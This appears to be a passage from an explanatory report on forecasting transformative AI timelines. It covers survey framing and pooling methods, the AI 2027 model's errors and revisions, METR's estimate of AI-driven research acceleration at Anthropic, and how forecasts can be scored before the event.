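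The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation of labour, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common choice (91 answers), followed by jobs in science (77) and healthcare (56). Full automation requires automating even the hardest job, which these respondents had just been thinking about. The people who answered about "every task" had no such prompt and may simply have pictured a typical task. If so, the date for tasks could be the wrong one.

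Respondents may also have read the two questions differently. Grace and colleagues think some might have included physical work in occupations but not in tasks, or might have given the date when employers would actually use the machines. The wording ruled out the second reading, but people do not always follow instructions in a long survey. Asking the occupations question first, with the same assumption as the tasks question, would help separate these explanations.

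The gap between the two dates lets people choose which one to quote. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) admitted that her headline forecast was "biasedly not including" the answers about occupations. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that quoted at least one of the dates, six gave only the tasks date and one gave both.

### From three answers to a curve

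Each person's answers give only three points on a probability distribution, so Grace and colleagues filled in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Gamma distributions are often used for waiting times and have two parameters, one for the curve's shape and another that stretches it along the time axis. The researchers chose the parameters that minimised Σ(pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², where pᵢ is the person's probability of arrival within tᵢ years and F(tᵢ) is the probability from the fitted curve.

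A gamma curve fits some people's answers well. Someone who gave the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format would put the 10%, 50% and 90% points at 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years has them at 4.9, 20 and 53 years.

Other answers fit less well, because a curve with two parameters can generally match only two of the three points. For example, if someone said 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years, a gamma curve that matches the first and last answers gives 24% at 20 years instead of 30%.

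The answers about occupations cause a different problem. In the fixed-years format, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve that passes through the last two points reaches 50% after nearly 160 years, around 2180. The answers cover only the first 50 years, so the late date comes entirely from the shape of the gamma curve. The fixed-probabilities group was asked directly how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation, and the median answer was 70.

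Adamczewski also objects to how the curves were fitted. Squared error penalises a gap of five percentage points equally at 50% and at 99%, although at 99% such a gap makes an unlikely outcome several times more likely. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, −Σ[pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))], which penalises such errors heavily. He also replaced the gamma with more flexible curves of his own that pass through all three points.

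These seem to be improvements for anyone who wants to know what an individual respondent thinks, but they hardly changed the pooled forecast. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small, though most of the original fits were already acceptable.

### Pooling two forecasters

Once each person has a curve, the survey needs a rule for combining the curves. Suppose there are only two people. The first is the forecaster from the six-year example, with a median of 6 years and a sigma of 1. The second has a median of 54 years and the same sigma.

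The most common way to pool forecasts, and the one Grace and colleagues used, is to take the mean of everyone's probabilities at each date. Another is to take the geometric mean of their odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). For two people, this means multiplying their odds, taking the square root and converting the result back into a probability. For example, the first forecaster gives a 50% chance within six years (odds of 1) and the second gives 1.4% (odds of 0.0142). The mean of the probabilities is 26%. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 1 × 0.0142, or 0.119, which is a probability of 11%.

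| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 3 years | 24% | 0.2% | 12% | 2.4% |
| 10% date | 1.7 years | 15 years | 2.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 50% date | 6 years | 54 years | 18 years | 18 years |
| 90% date | 21.6 years | 194 years | 126 years | 56 years |

Both rules put the 50% date at 18 years. This always happens with two people, because when two probabilities add up to 100%, their odds multiply to 1. The median date therefore doesn't show how much the rules differ. Under the mean, the chance of arrival within three years is five times higher, and the 80% interval ends 70 years later.

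A third rule is to take the median, which for two people is the midpoint of their answers. The result depends on whether one uses their probabilities or their dates. The midpoint of the two probabilities is the same as the mean, so the 50% date is again 18 years. The midpoint of the two median dates is 30 years. With an odd number of people there is always a middle answer, so this ambiguity disappears, which is one reason to prefer the median in a large survey.

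If we add a third forecaster with a median of 9 years and the same sigma, the pooled 50% date is 9 years away under the median, 13 under the mean of probabilities and about 15 under the geometric mean of odds. If the most sceptical forecaster's median is then raised from 54 years to 540, the median rule still gives 9 years, while the mean of probabilities rises only to about 15 and the geometric mean of odds rises to 36.

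That jump is desirable only to the extent that one trusts extreme forecasts. A rule whose result barely moves throws away information if the sceptic has strong evidence, but the geometric mean lets one bad forecast dominate two reasonable ones if the sceptic is just overconfident. Adamczewski finds the geometric mean theoretically appealing but thinks it is advisable only when extreme predictions can be taken at face value.

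The geometric mean of odds could not be used directly in this survey because, for nearly every year, some fitted curves were so close to 0% or 100% that the pooled figure became exactly 0 or 1. Capping the extremes, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1%, avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the caps chosen. Adamczewski found that, for these data, the ordinary mean gave roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with caps at 10% and 90%. He considers those caps quite extreme, given that the survey itself asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

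Averaging the years works even worse, because a few enormous answers raise the mean far above most of the others. In the fixed-probabilities format, the mean answer for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For full automation of labour, the mean was about 784,000 years.

### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski's preferred curve for the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original curve for tasks gave the same probabilities for 2031, 2047 and 2110. The original curve for occupations gave a 20% chance by 2051 and 80% by 2843.

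He changed the calculation by using the flexible curves, pooling with the median, and combining the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. When he kept tasks and occupations separate, the first two changes gave 50% dates very similar to the original ones. So most of the move from 2047 to 2073 must come from including the occupations answers, and the pooling rule mattered mainly in the tails, much as in the two-person example. This effect on the tails is why his 80% date could be slightly earlier than the original one for tasks, even though he had added much later answers.

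Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the two questions is an improvement. He argues that readers will remember one number whatever the analysts do, so the analysts should supply one that doesn't ignore half the evidence. This is reasonable if the two questions are different framings of the same event. But if people actually think that occupations are harder to automate, 2073 blends two separate forecasts and answers neither question.

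His confidence in median pooling is "very low". He chose it because the result is the same whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years, and he calls the mean a reasonable option too. The median always produced a more concentrated distribution than the mean, which may not be an advantage, since forecasters in this field have tended to be overconfident. The survey can't show which method is better, so readers should probably treat the difference between the two curves as part of the uncertainty.

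He is much more confident ("very high") that a summary should show how far the experts disagree. For full automation by 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance of 1% or less and a quarter gave 60% or more. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. On occupations alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so a pooled probability in the middle would match the views of very few respondents.

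The original graphs showed a sample of individual curves and a narrow band around the average, which a casual reader could easily mistake for the range of opinion. The band was a 95% confidence interval for the average, and it was narrow because the survey had many respondents. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole graph.

Even the disagreement is hard to interpret, since the wording created some of it. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. He still thinks pooling answers across the different wordings is necessary for a useful result, and notes that Grace and colleagues had already pooled answers from the two formats.

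AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* listed the results as still to come, and it has now published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The subtitle suggests that the forecast dates have moved earlier again, but the answers were already at least ten months old when the FAQ appeared. A large survey that takes this long to publish can be well out of date by the time it is released, however carefully its analysts pool the answers.

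### Forecasting a vote instead of an event

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, had a different wording problem in 2025. Its first report described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario.

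The experts forecast what percentage of LEAP's own members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their 23% for "rapid" is therefore a predicted vote share, not a probability of rapid progress, and it is compatible with many different probabilities.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has an 11% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Her expected share for "rapid" is therefore 0.11 × 90% + 0.89 × 15%, or about 23%. A second expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and expects the whole panel to answer correctly. His expected share is also 23%, though he considers rapid progress about twice as likely as she does.

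The best answer also depended on how the institute scored it. The institute used squared error, which rewards the average share, so the first expert should say 23%. Under absolute error, she should have said 15%, the share she expects in the most likely case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one panellist later admitted misreading the question. Readers therefore can't recover the panel's probability of rapid progress from the answers, even approximately.

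After outside readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. The institute also agreed that it should have included the words "best match" from the start. Those words matter because panellists could not choose "none of these". Even the slow scenario had AI completing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, so anyone who expected less than that still had to count that as "slow".

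It was reasonable for the institute to ask about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and a vote gives it something definite to score the forecasts against. The institute also argued that predicting other experts' views separates a stubborn panellist's opinion from the group's. The mistake affected one question out of eighteen and did not undermine the rest of the report. But the institute could have met the same aim by asking for the probability that a majority of the panel would choose "rapid". LEAP's 2026 question about AGI works this way. The answer is a genuine probability, even though the event is still a verdict by the panel.

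### Date questions on crowd platforms

On a Metaculus date question, each user draws a probability curve over a range of dates instead of answering for fixed years or fixed probabilities. Users can put some probability beyond the end of the range to allow for very late arrival or "never". Metaculus combines the curves, giving more weight to recent forecasts, and displays the median and middle half of the combined forecast.

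Drawing the whole curve at once avoids the dips in the forecasts that AI Digest collected from separate questions. Separate questions also resemble the Syria experiment, because someone who sees only the question about 2040 isn't reminded to compare their answer with one for 2030.

The crowd's date depends at least as much on the rules for settling the question. Metaculus publishes these in advance, and its staff apply them when something happens that might count. To count as the first general AI system, a single system has to pass the two-hour conversation with human judges, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, do well in every subject of a broad knowledge exam, and solve nearly all of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

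The question therefore resolves only when the last of these arrives. An AI could transform office work and research while the question stayed open because no robot had good enough hands. Someone also has to run the tests and announce the result. Companies may have little reason to organise a two-hour conversation test for a system that customers already use, so the question could resolve well after an AI is able to pass. A forecaster who applies the rules as written should give a later date than one who forecasts "AGI" in the ordinary sense. The crowd probably includes both kinds of forecaster, and we can't tell from the median how many there are of each.

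Measurable milestones reduce this ambiguity, though people can still disagree about when they will be reached. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP when an AI would complete software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more, with an 80% success rate on METR's benchmark. The median 50% date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups answered the same question, so the definition of the milestone is unlikely to explain the nine-year gap between the superforecasters and the public. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 were much closer. All three medians for the longest task that AI could complete at that success rate were between three and four hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began.

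## Why do forecast dates keep moving, and when is that a mistake?

In January 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. A year later it was December 2030. By November 2026 he and his colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which they treat as the same milestone as AGI, would arrive before 2028. A forecast date can move because time passes without the milestone arriving, because new evidence comes in, or because someone finds an error in the forecast. Only an error implies that the earlier date was a mistake, and most published revisions mix all three causes.

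### When nothing happens

Suppose a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is 0.9^t, which falls to one half at 6.6 years, so a forecaster's median is 6.6 years away. If a year passes and the milestone has not arrived, the chance for each coming year is still 10%, and her median is still 6.6 years away. The date she quotes is now a year later, although her estimate of the yearly chance has not changed.

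In the six-year example, after three uneventful years the forecaster can rule out the 24% of her distribution that covered them. She rescales the remaining 76% to 100%, so her new median is the point where her original cumulative probability reached 62% (24% plus half of 76%). That is year 8.2, which is 2.2 years later than her original median.

| Uneventful years so far | Constant 10% risk: median date | Constant 10% risk: wait from now | Six-year example: median date | Six-year example: wait from now |
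|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 6.6 | 6.6 years | Year 6.0 | 6.0 years |
| 1 | Year 7.6 | 6.6 years | Year 6.3 | 5.3 years |
| 3 | Year 9.6 | 6.6 years | Year 8.2 | 5.2 years |
| 6 | Year 12.6 | 6.6 years | Year 11.8 | 5.8 years |
| 12 | Year 18.6 | 6.6 years | Year 19.2 | 7.2 years |

Her wait shrinks at first, because the yearly risk in a lognormal distribution starts low and rises. It grows again later, because a long delay suggests that the milestone is one of the slow ones. The date keeps moving later in both columns, so a forecast that always puts a milestone six years away is not necessarily a bad one.

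### Probabilities for a fixed date

The probability of arrival by a fixed date behaves differently. Suppose the same forecaster starts with a 70% chance of arrival by year 10. There is a 24% chance that the milestone arrives within the first three years, which would raise her probability to 100%. If it doesn't, her probability falls to 60%. Weighted by their chances, these two outcomes average 70%, the same as her starting probability.

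The same is true of any coherent forecaster and any kind of evidence. If she expected next year's news to raise her probability on average, she would have a reason to raise it today. She can think a small fall is likely, as here, but only if a less likely, larger rise balances it.

This is not true of the median date. She knows today that there is a 76% chance she will be quoting year 8.2 in three years. Even if we count the other cases at the date the milestone arrived, the average is 6.6, not 6. The public record is also selective, since nobody issues a new median for a milestone that has already happened. A series of later and later dates is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster. Comparing her probabilities for the same calendar date is more informative, since steady movement in one direction would be suspicious there.

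### Two forecasters' records

Few forecasters have left a long enough record to study, but Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have. In January 2026, AI Futures Project compiled a history of their forecasts, partly to correct newspaper accounts of their revisions. The table lists the main changes.

| When | Forecaster | Median for AGI | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kokotajlo | 2070 | None |
| November 2020 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | None |
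| 2021 | Lifland | 2060 | Suspected that people in AI safety lean towards early dates |
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| December 2022 | Kokotajlo | 2027 | None, but he had just joined OpenAI |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | Lifland | 2032 | Early results of his own model; high AI scores on research tasks |
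| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | Mainly Lifland's model |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | Final results of the model |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | Followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
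| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Early results of a new model |

The oldest entries are not very reliable. The project inferred Kokotajlo's median of 2070 from a 30% chance by 2040 that he had entered on Metaculus. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI, so some of the drop from 2070 may come from the change of milestone. Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he changed his forecast in 2024, and he attributes a move to 2035 in the middle of that year partly to spending time around people with earlier dates. That is a good reason to update if those people had better evidence, but it could also be conformity.

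Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, even though two years without AGI should by themselves have moved it later. If his distribution had the same shape as the one in the six-year example, that wait would have moved the median to about the end of 2028. To keep it at 2027, he must have seen enough evidence of fast progress to cancel a delay of roughly a year and a half.

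Over the next twelve months, his median moved later by about three and a half years. The passing of a year without the predicted event explains only eight months of that shift under a lognormal distribution, or a year under a constant risk. Evidence and new modelling must account for the rest.

Forecasters can move a date later even when progress speeds up, if they had allowed for even faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reported that the length of coding task AI could handle had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024. But he had thought a much bigger jump was possible, to eight-hour tasks by August 2025, and that didn't happen.

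### Errors in the *AI 2027* model

The best-documented errors are in the model that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its milestone was a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding standard than an Automated Coder. A couple of months later, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked through the code and published a long critique.

The criticism was mainly of an assumption about acceleration. The forecasters gave roughly a 40–45% chance that each doubling of the task length AI can handle would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 4.05 and about 3.6 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), so the formula gives no meaningful result beyond that point.

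Because of this, the starting point hardly matters. Task length reaches ten years (about 20,000 working hours) after 37 months if it starts at 15 minutes, the value in the model, and after 45 months if it starts at 15 nanoseconds. A Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035, probably because other runs assumed steady doubling.

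titotal accepted that a curve can fail in the long run and still be a fair approximation for a few years. The objection was that nothing in the data favoured this curve over many others, and that the original model treated the 10% as certain although the result depended heavily on it. One supporting argument also pointed the wrong way. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and counted this as a sign of acceleration. But a shrinking delay makes progress look faster in the release dates than it really was.

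Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that titotal had found real mistakes, and paid a $500 bounty for them. They dropped the argument about release delays, agreed that a graph they had posted on social media did not represent the model's typical path, and conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They did not accept that modellers should leave out influences for which no data exist yet, and they defended the model as the "least bad" one available. The revised version had medians of 2029 and 2030 and still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. At first they expected the critique to leave their overall medians roughly unchanged, but they later added that it might move them significantly.

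titotal seems right about the curve. An arbitrary curve is mainly a reason for a wider distribution, though, and it doesn't show by itself that the date should be later. Lifland's move to 2033 in July 2025 combined the corrections with new evidence, and his record doesn't separate the two.

AI Futures Project then rebuilt the model and reported in December 2025 that the new version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. New evidence contradicted that assumption less than a year later.

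### From April to August 2026

In spring, the dates began to move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Both medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

The update gave several reasons. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and newly tested models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to handle three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but he reduced this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if each doubling takes four months.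 So perhaps a third of his revision came from a judgement about what the milestone requires, and the rest from measured progress and his interpretation of it.

In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to anchor the model, using either AI companies' revenue or "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

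His estimate of 2 was a compromise between sources that disagreed widely. METR had found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study, but thought those figures too low. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. After combining the methods in the full model and making their own adjustments, the forecasters arrived at these dates for an Automated Coder.

| August 2026 forecast | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
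|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The team described its timelines as only slightly shorter, and took some encouragement from the agreement between the three methods.

### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until the end of October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

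The public evidence comes mostly from a single measure, Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

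A speed-up matters more for timelines if AI caused it, because better AI should then increase it further. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the baseline of 1 gives about 1.7, which matches the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's work.

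In August they had given it less than a 4% chance, even under Kokotajlo's settings. A calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, helps explain why. Researchers improve algorithms, but overall progress also depends on training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work about 4 to 9 times as fast. The low end assumes that algorithms need to improve only twice as fast. Cotra thinks the factor today may be closer to 10, because the easiest ideas get used up sooner.

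The same steps for a 1.7-fold speed-up give roughly 4 to 6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Kokotajlo's August estimates imply that programmers would be working about 2.5 times as fast by November, and programming is only part of research. A 1.7-fold overall speed-up was therefore far in the tail of his distribution. This reconstruction is rough, and Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong in the model.

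METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and publish its main conclusions, but the removed material includes its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider who adopts the 80% figure is therefore relying largely on METR's judgement. This is reasonable, because METR has a good reputation and took no payment from Anthropic, but the figure justifies a smaller update than it would if the evidence were public.

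### Forecasting again after a surprise

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues released new forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher, using several simple extrapolations and the August model.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
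| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, assuming software progress can sustain itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

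For the last method, the team kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate and took their median. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later because the speed-up was growing more slowly in the remaining simulations.

Filtering is the correct way to update if the model is sound and reality followed one of its unusual paths. It is less useful if the model is wrong. Suppose that in August someone was 90% sure the model was sound, and thought a better model would have given a 1.7-fold speed-up a 30% chance, compared with this model's 4%. After seeing the speed-up, she should be only about 55% sure (0.9 × 4% against 0.1 × 30%). She should then give the February date about three-fifths of the weight she would have given it when she was 90% sure. The team did not simply adopt that date, and forecast only that the milestone would "likely" arrive at some point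 in 2027.

The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several inputs come from Anthropic's staff or models, and most of the methods extrapolate from about a year of data. If that year was unusual, those methods would all be wrong in the same direction.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with that position. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but that compute for experiments is a likely cause. He also thinks we can infer little from the findings about the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. METR did not study that step, which people who forecast late dates often expect to be slow because companies would have to collect data in fields outside AI research.

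Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly separates the questions. He updates strongly towards AI research being automated soon, and less strongly towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. Shortages of compute could still limit the later stages. His reasoning also suggests that earlier dates may be justified even if AI did not cause the faster progress. In that case, either some other input grew, such as staff or experimental compute, or a given amount of effort now produces more progress. The second explanation would also bring the dates forward.

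These arguments suggest that METR's estimate should move the forecast date for the Superhuman AI Researcher more than the date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. A forecaster who moved both dates by the same amount would be assuming that the second milestone follows quickly from the first.

### Inconsistency, overreaction or updating?

A forecaster can move a date later and then earlier without contradicting himself. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his dates later after a year in which AI progressed less than he had allowed for. In 2026, he moved them earlier after a year in which it progressed more. Revisions in only one direction would have been stranger, because readers could then have predicted the next one.

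Overreaction is harder to rule out, but a rough test is possible. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes in their forecast add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question is settled. For a forecaster who starts at 60%, that average is 0.24. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029. For January 2025 and November 2026, his probabilities for the same date have to be guessed from his medians, but about 60% seems plausible for both. The fall to 28% and the rise back to 60% contribute about 0.20 (2 × 0.32²), and because he is back at 60%, he should expect another 0.24 before the question is settled. The total of 0.44 is nearly twice the average for a coherent forecaster who starts at 60%.

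This weakly suggests that he moved too far at least once, but it doesn't show which time, and a single question can easily exceed the average by that much. Some of the movement may also come from the project's decision in August 2026 to forecast a world without slowdowns, which slightly changed the question.

Others think forecasters updated too slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that anyone who made a major update after METR's assessment had probably been mistaken before it. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months, and Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest where the evidence was already public, because a forecaster who had given it proper weight would have updated in several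 smaller steps.

There was reason to discount that evidence, though, because it came from companies with an interest in appearing to be ahead, and surveys of their staff are easy to doubt. Part of METR's contribution was to have outsiders look at the data. Mowshowitz doesn't go as far as the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he says the updates are in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting, and he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

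A revision is easier to judge when the forecaster has said in advance what would cause it. In April 2026, after Anthropic reported that its staff felt four times as productive with its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* promised to move its dates radically earlier if the figure was real. It also asked Anthropic how the survey question was worded and how long people had spent answering. A reader who knows the condition can check whether it was met when the forecast changes, and can also notice if it was met but the forecast stayed the same.

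## How can a timeline be scored before the event happens?

A weather forecaster who often gives a 70% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about 70% of those days. If it does, those forecasts are well calibrated. Nobody can check a timeline for transformative AI this way, because the milestone will arrive at most once. If it arrives, forecasters who gave that year a high probability will deserve some credit, but one who gave it 5% may still have had a sensible distribution, since events with a 5% chance do happen. A single curve implies a probability for every year, but these aren't separate tests because the same event settles all of them.

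Before the event happens, the evidence about a timeline comes from the years that pass without the milestone and from the forecaster's record on smaller events that happen sooner.

### When the named year passes

Suppose one forecaster makes a point prediction that a milestone will arrive within three years. He gives no probability but sounds about 95% sure. The forecaster from the six-year example gives the same period a 24% chance. A reader compares each forecast with a much slower one, which has a median of 18 years and gives the first three years a 3.7% chance. She starts each comparison undecided, with 50% on each of the two forecasts.

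Three years then pass without the milestone. This outcome had a 5% chance under the point prediction and a 96% chance under the slow forecast, so the reader's confidence in the point prediction drops from 50% to 5% (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.96)). The six-year forecaster had given it a 76% chance, so confidence in her forecast drops only to 44% (0.76 / (0.76 + 0.96)), and would still be 27% after twelve years without the milestone.

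If the milestone had arrived within the three years, confidence in the six-year forecaster would have risen to 87%, and confidence in the point prediction to 96%. Critics can fairly complain that a wide distribution is hard to refute, but it also gains less credibility than a bold prediction that comes true.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That November they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, the scenario's date will have been wrong, but this would be only modest evidence against the probability distributions behind it. The AI Futures Project's newer forecast would lose more credibility if 2027 passed with neither a Superhuman AI Researcher nor a deliberate slowdown. If "likely" in 2027 means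 70%, and a rival forecast gives that year 10%, this outcome would cut an undecided reader's confidence in the project's forecast from 50% to 25%.

### Scoring a "by this date" question

Two scoring rules are common for yes-or-no questions, and lower scores are better in both. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability that the event happens by the date, and o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens by the date and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

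| Probability of arrival by the date | Brier score if it arrives | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it arrives | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 24% | 0.58 | 0.06 | 1.43 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The Brier score and the log score differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so if the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.01% chance scores barely worse than one who gave it 1%. Under the log score, the first forecaster's penalty is 9.2, twice the second's 4.6, and the penalty for saying 0% is infinite. The log score is therefore better at separating forecasts of very early arrival, where the probabilities are small, but one rash forecast can dominate a long record.

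Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 30%, she expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 for saying 30%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for saying 0%. If the score were instead the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, she would expect 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%, so she would do better to report 0% than the probability she believes.

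No scoring rule solves the main problem with timelines, which is that every "by this date" question settles as "no" until the milestone arrives, so whoever gave the lowest probability gets the best score. Even if the six-year forecast is exactly right, there is a 76% chance that the forecaster with the longer timeline has the better score after three years.

A forecast can earn a good score that gives no hint of how close the event is. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users whether this would happen before July 2025. The median answer was 1%, and no AI had solved one by then, so the crowd earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. AI solved one fourteen months later, though the 1% may well have been reasonable.

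In principle, one could score the whole curve by adding up the Brier scores for every possible date. Statisticians call this total the continuous ranked probability score, but nobody can calculate it in full until the milestone arrives.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

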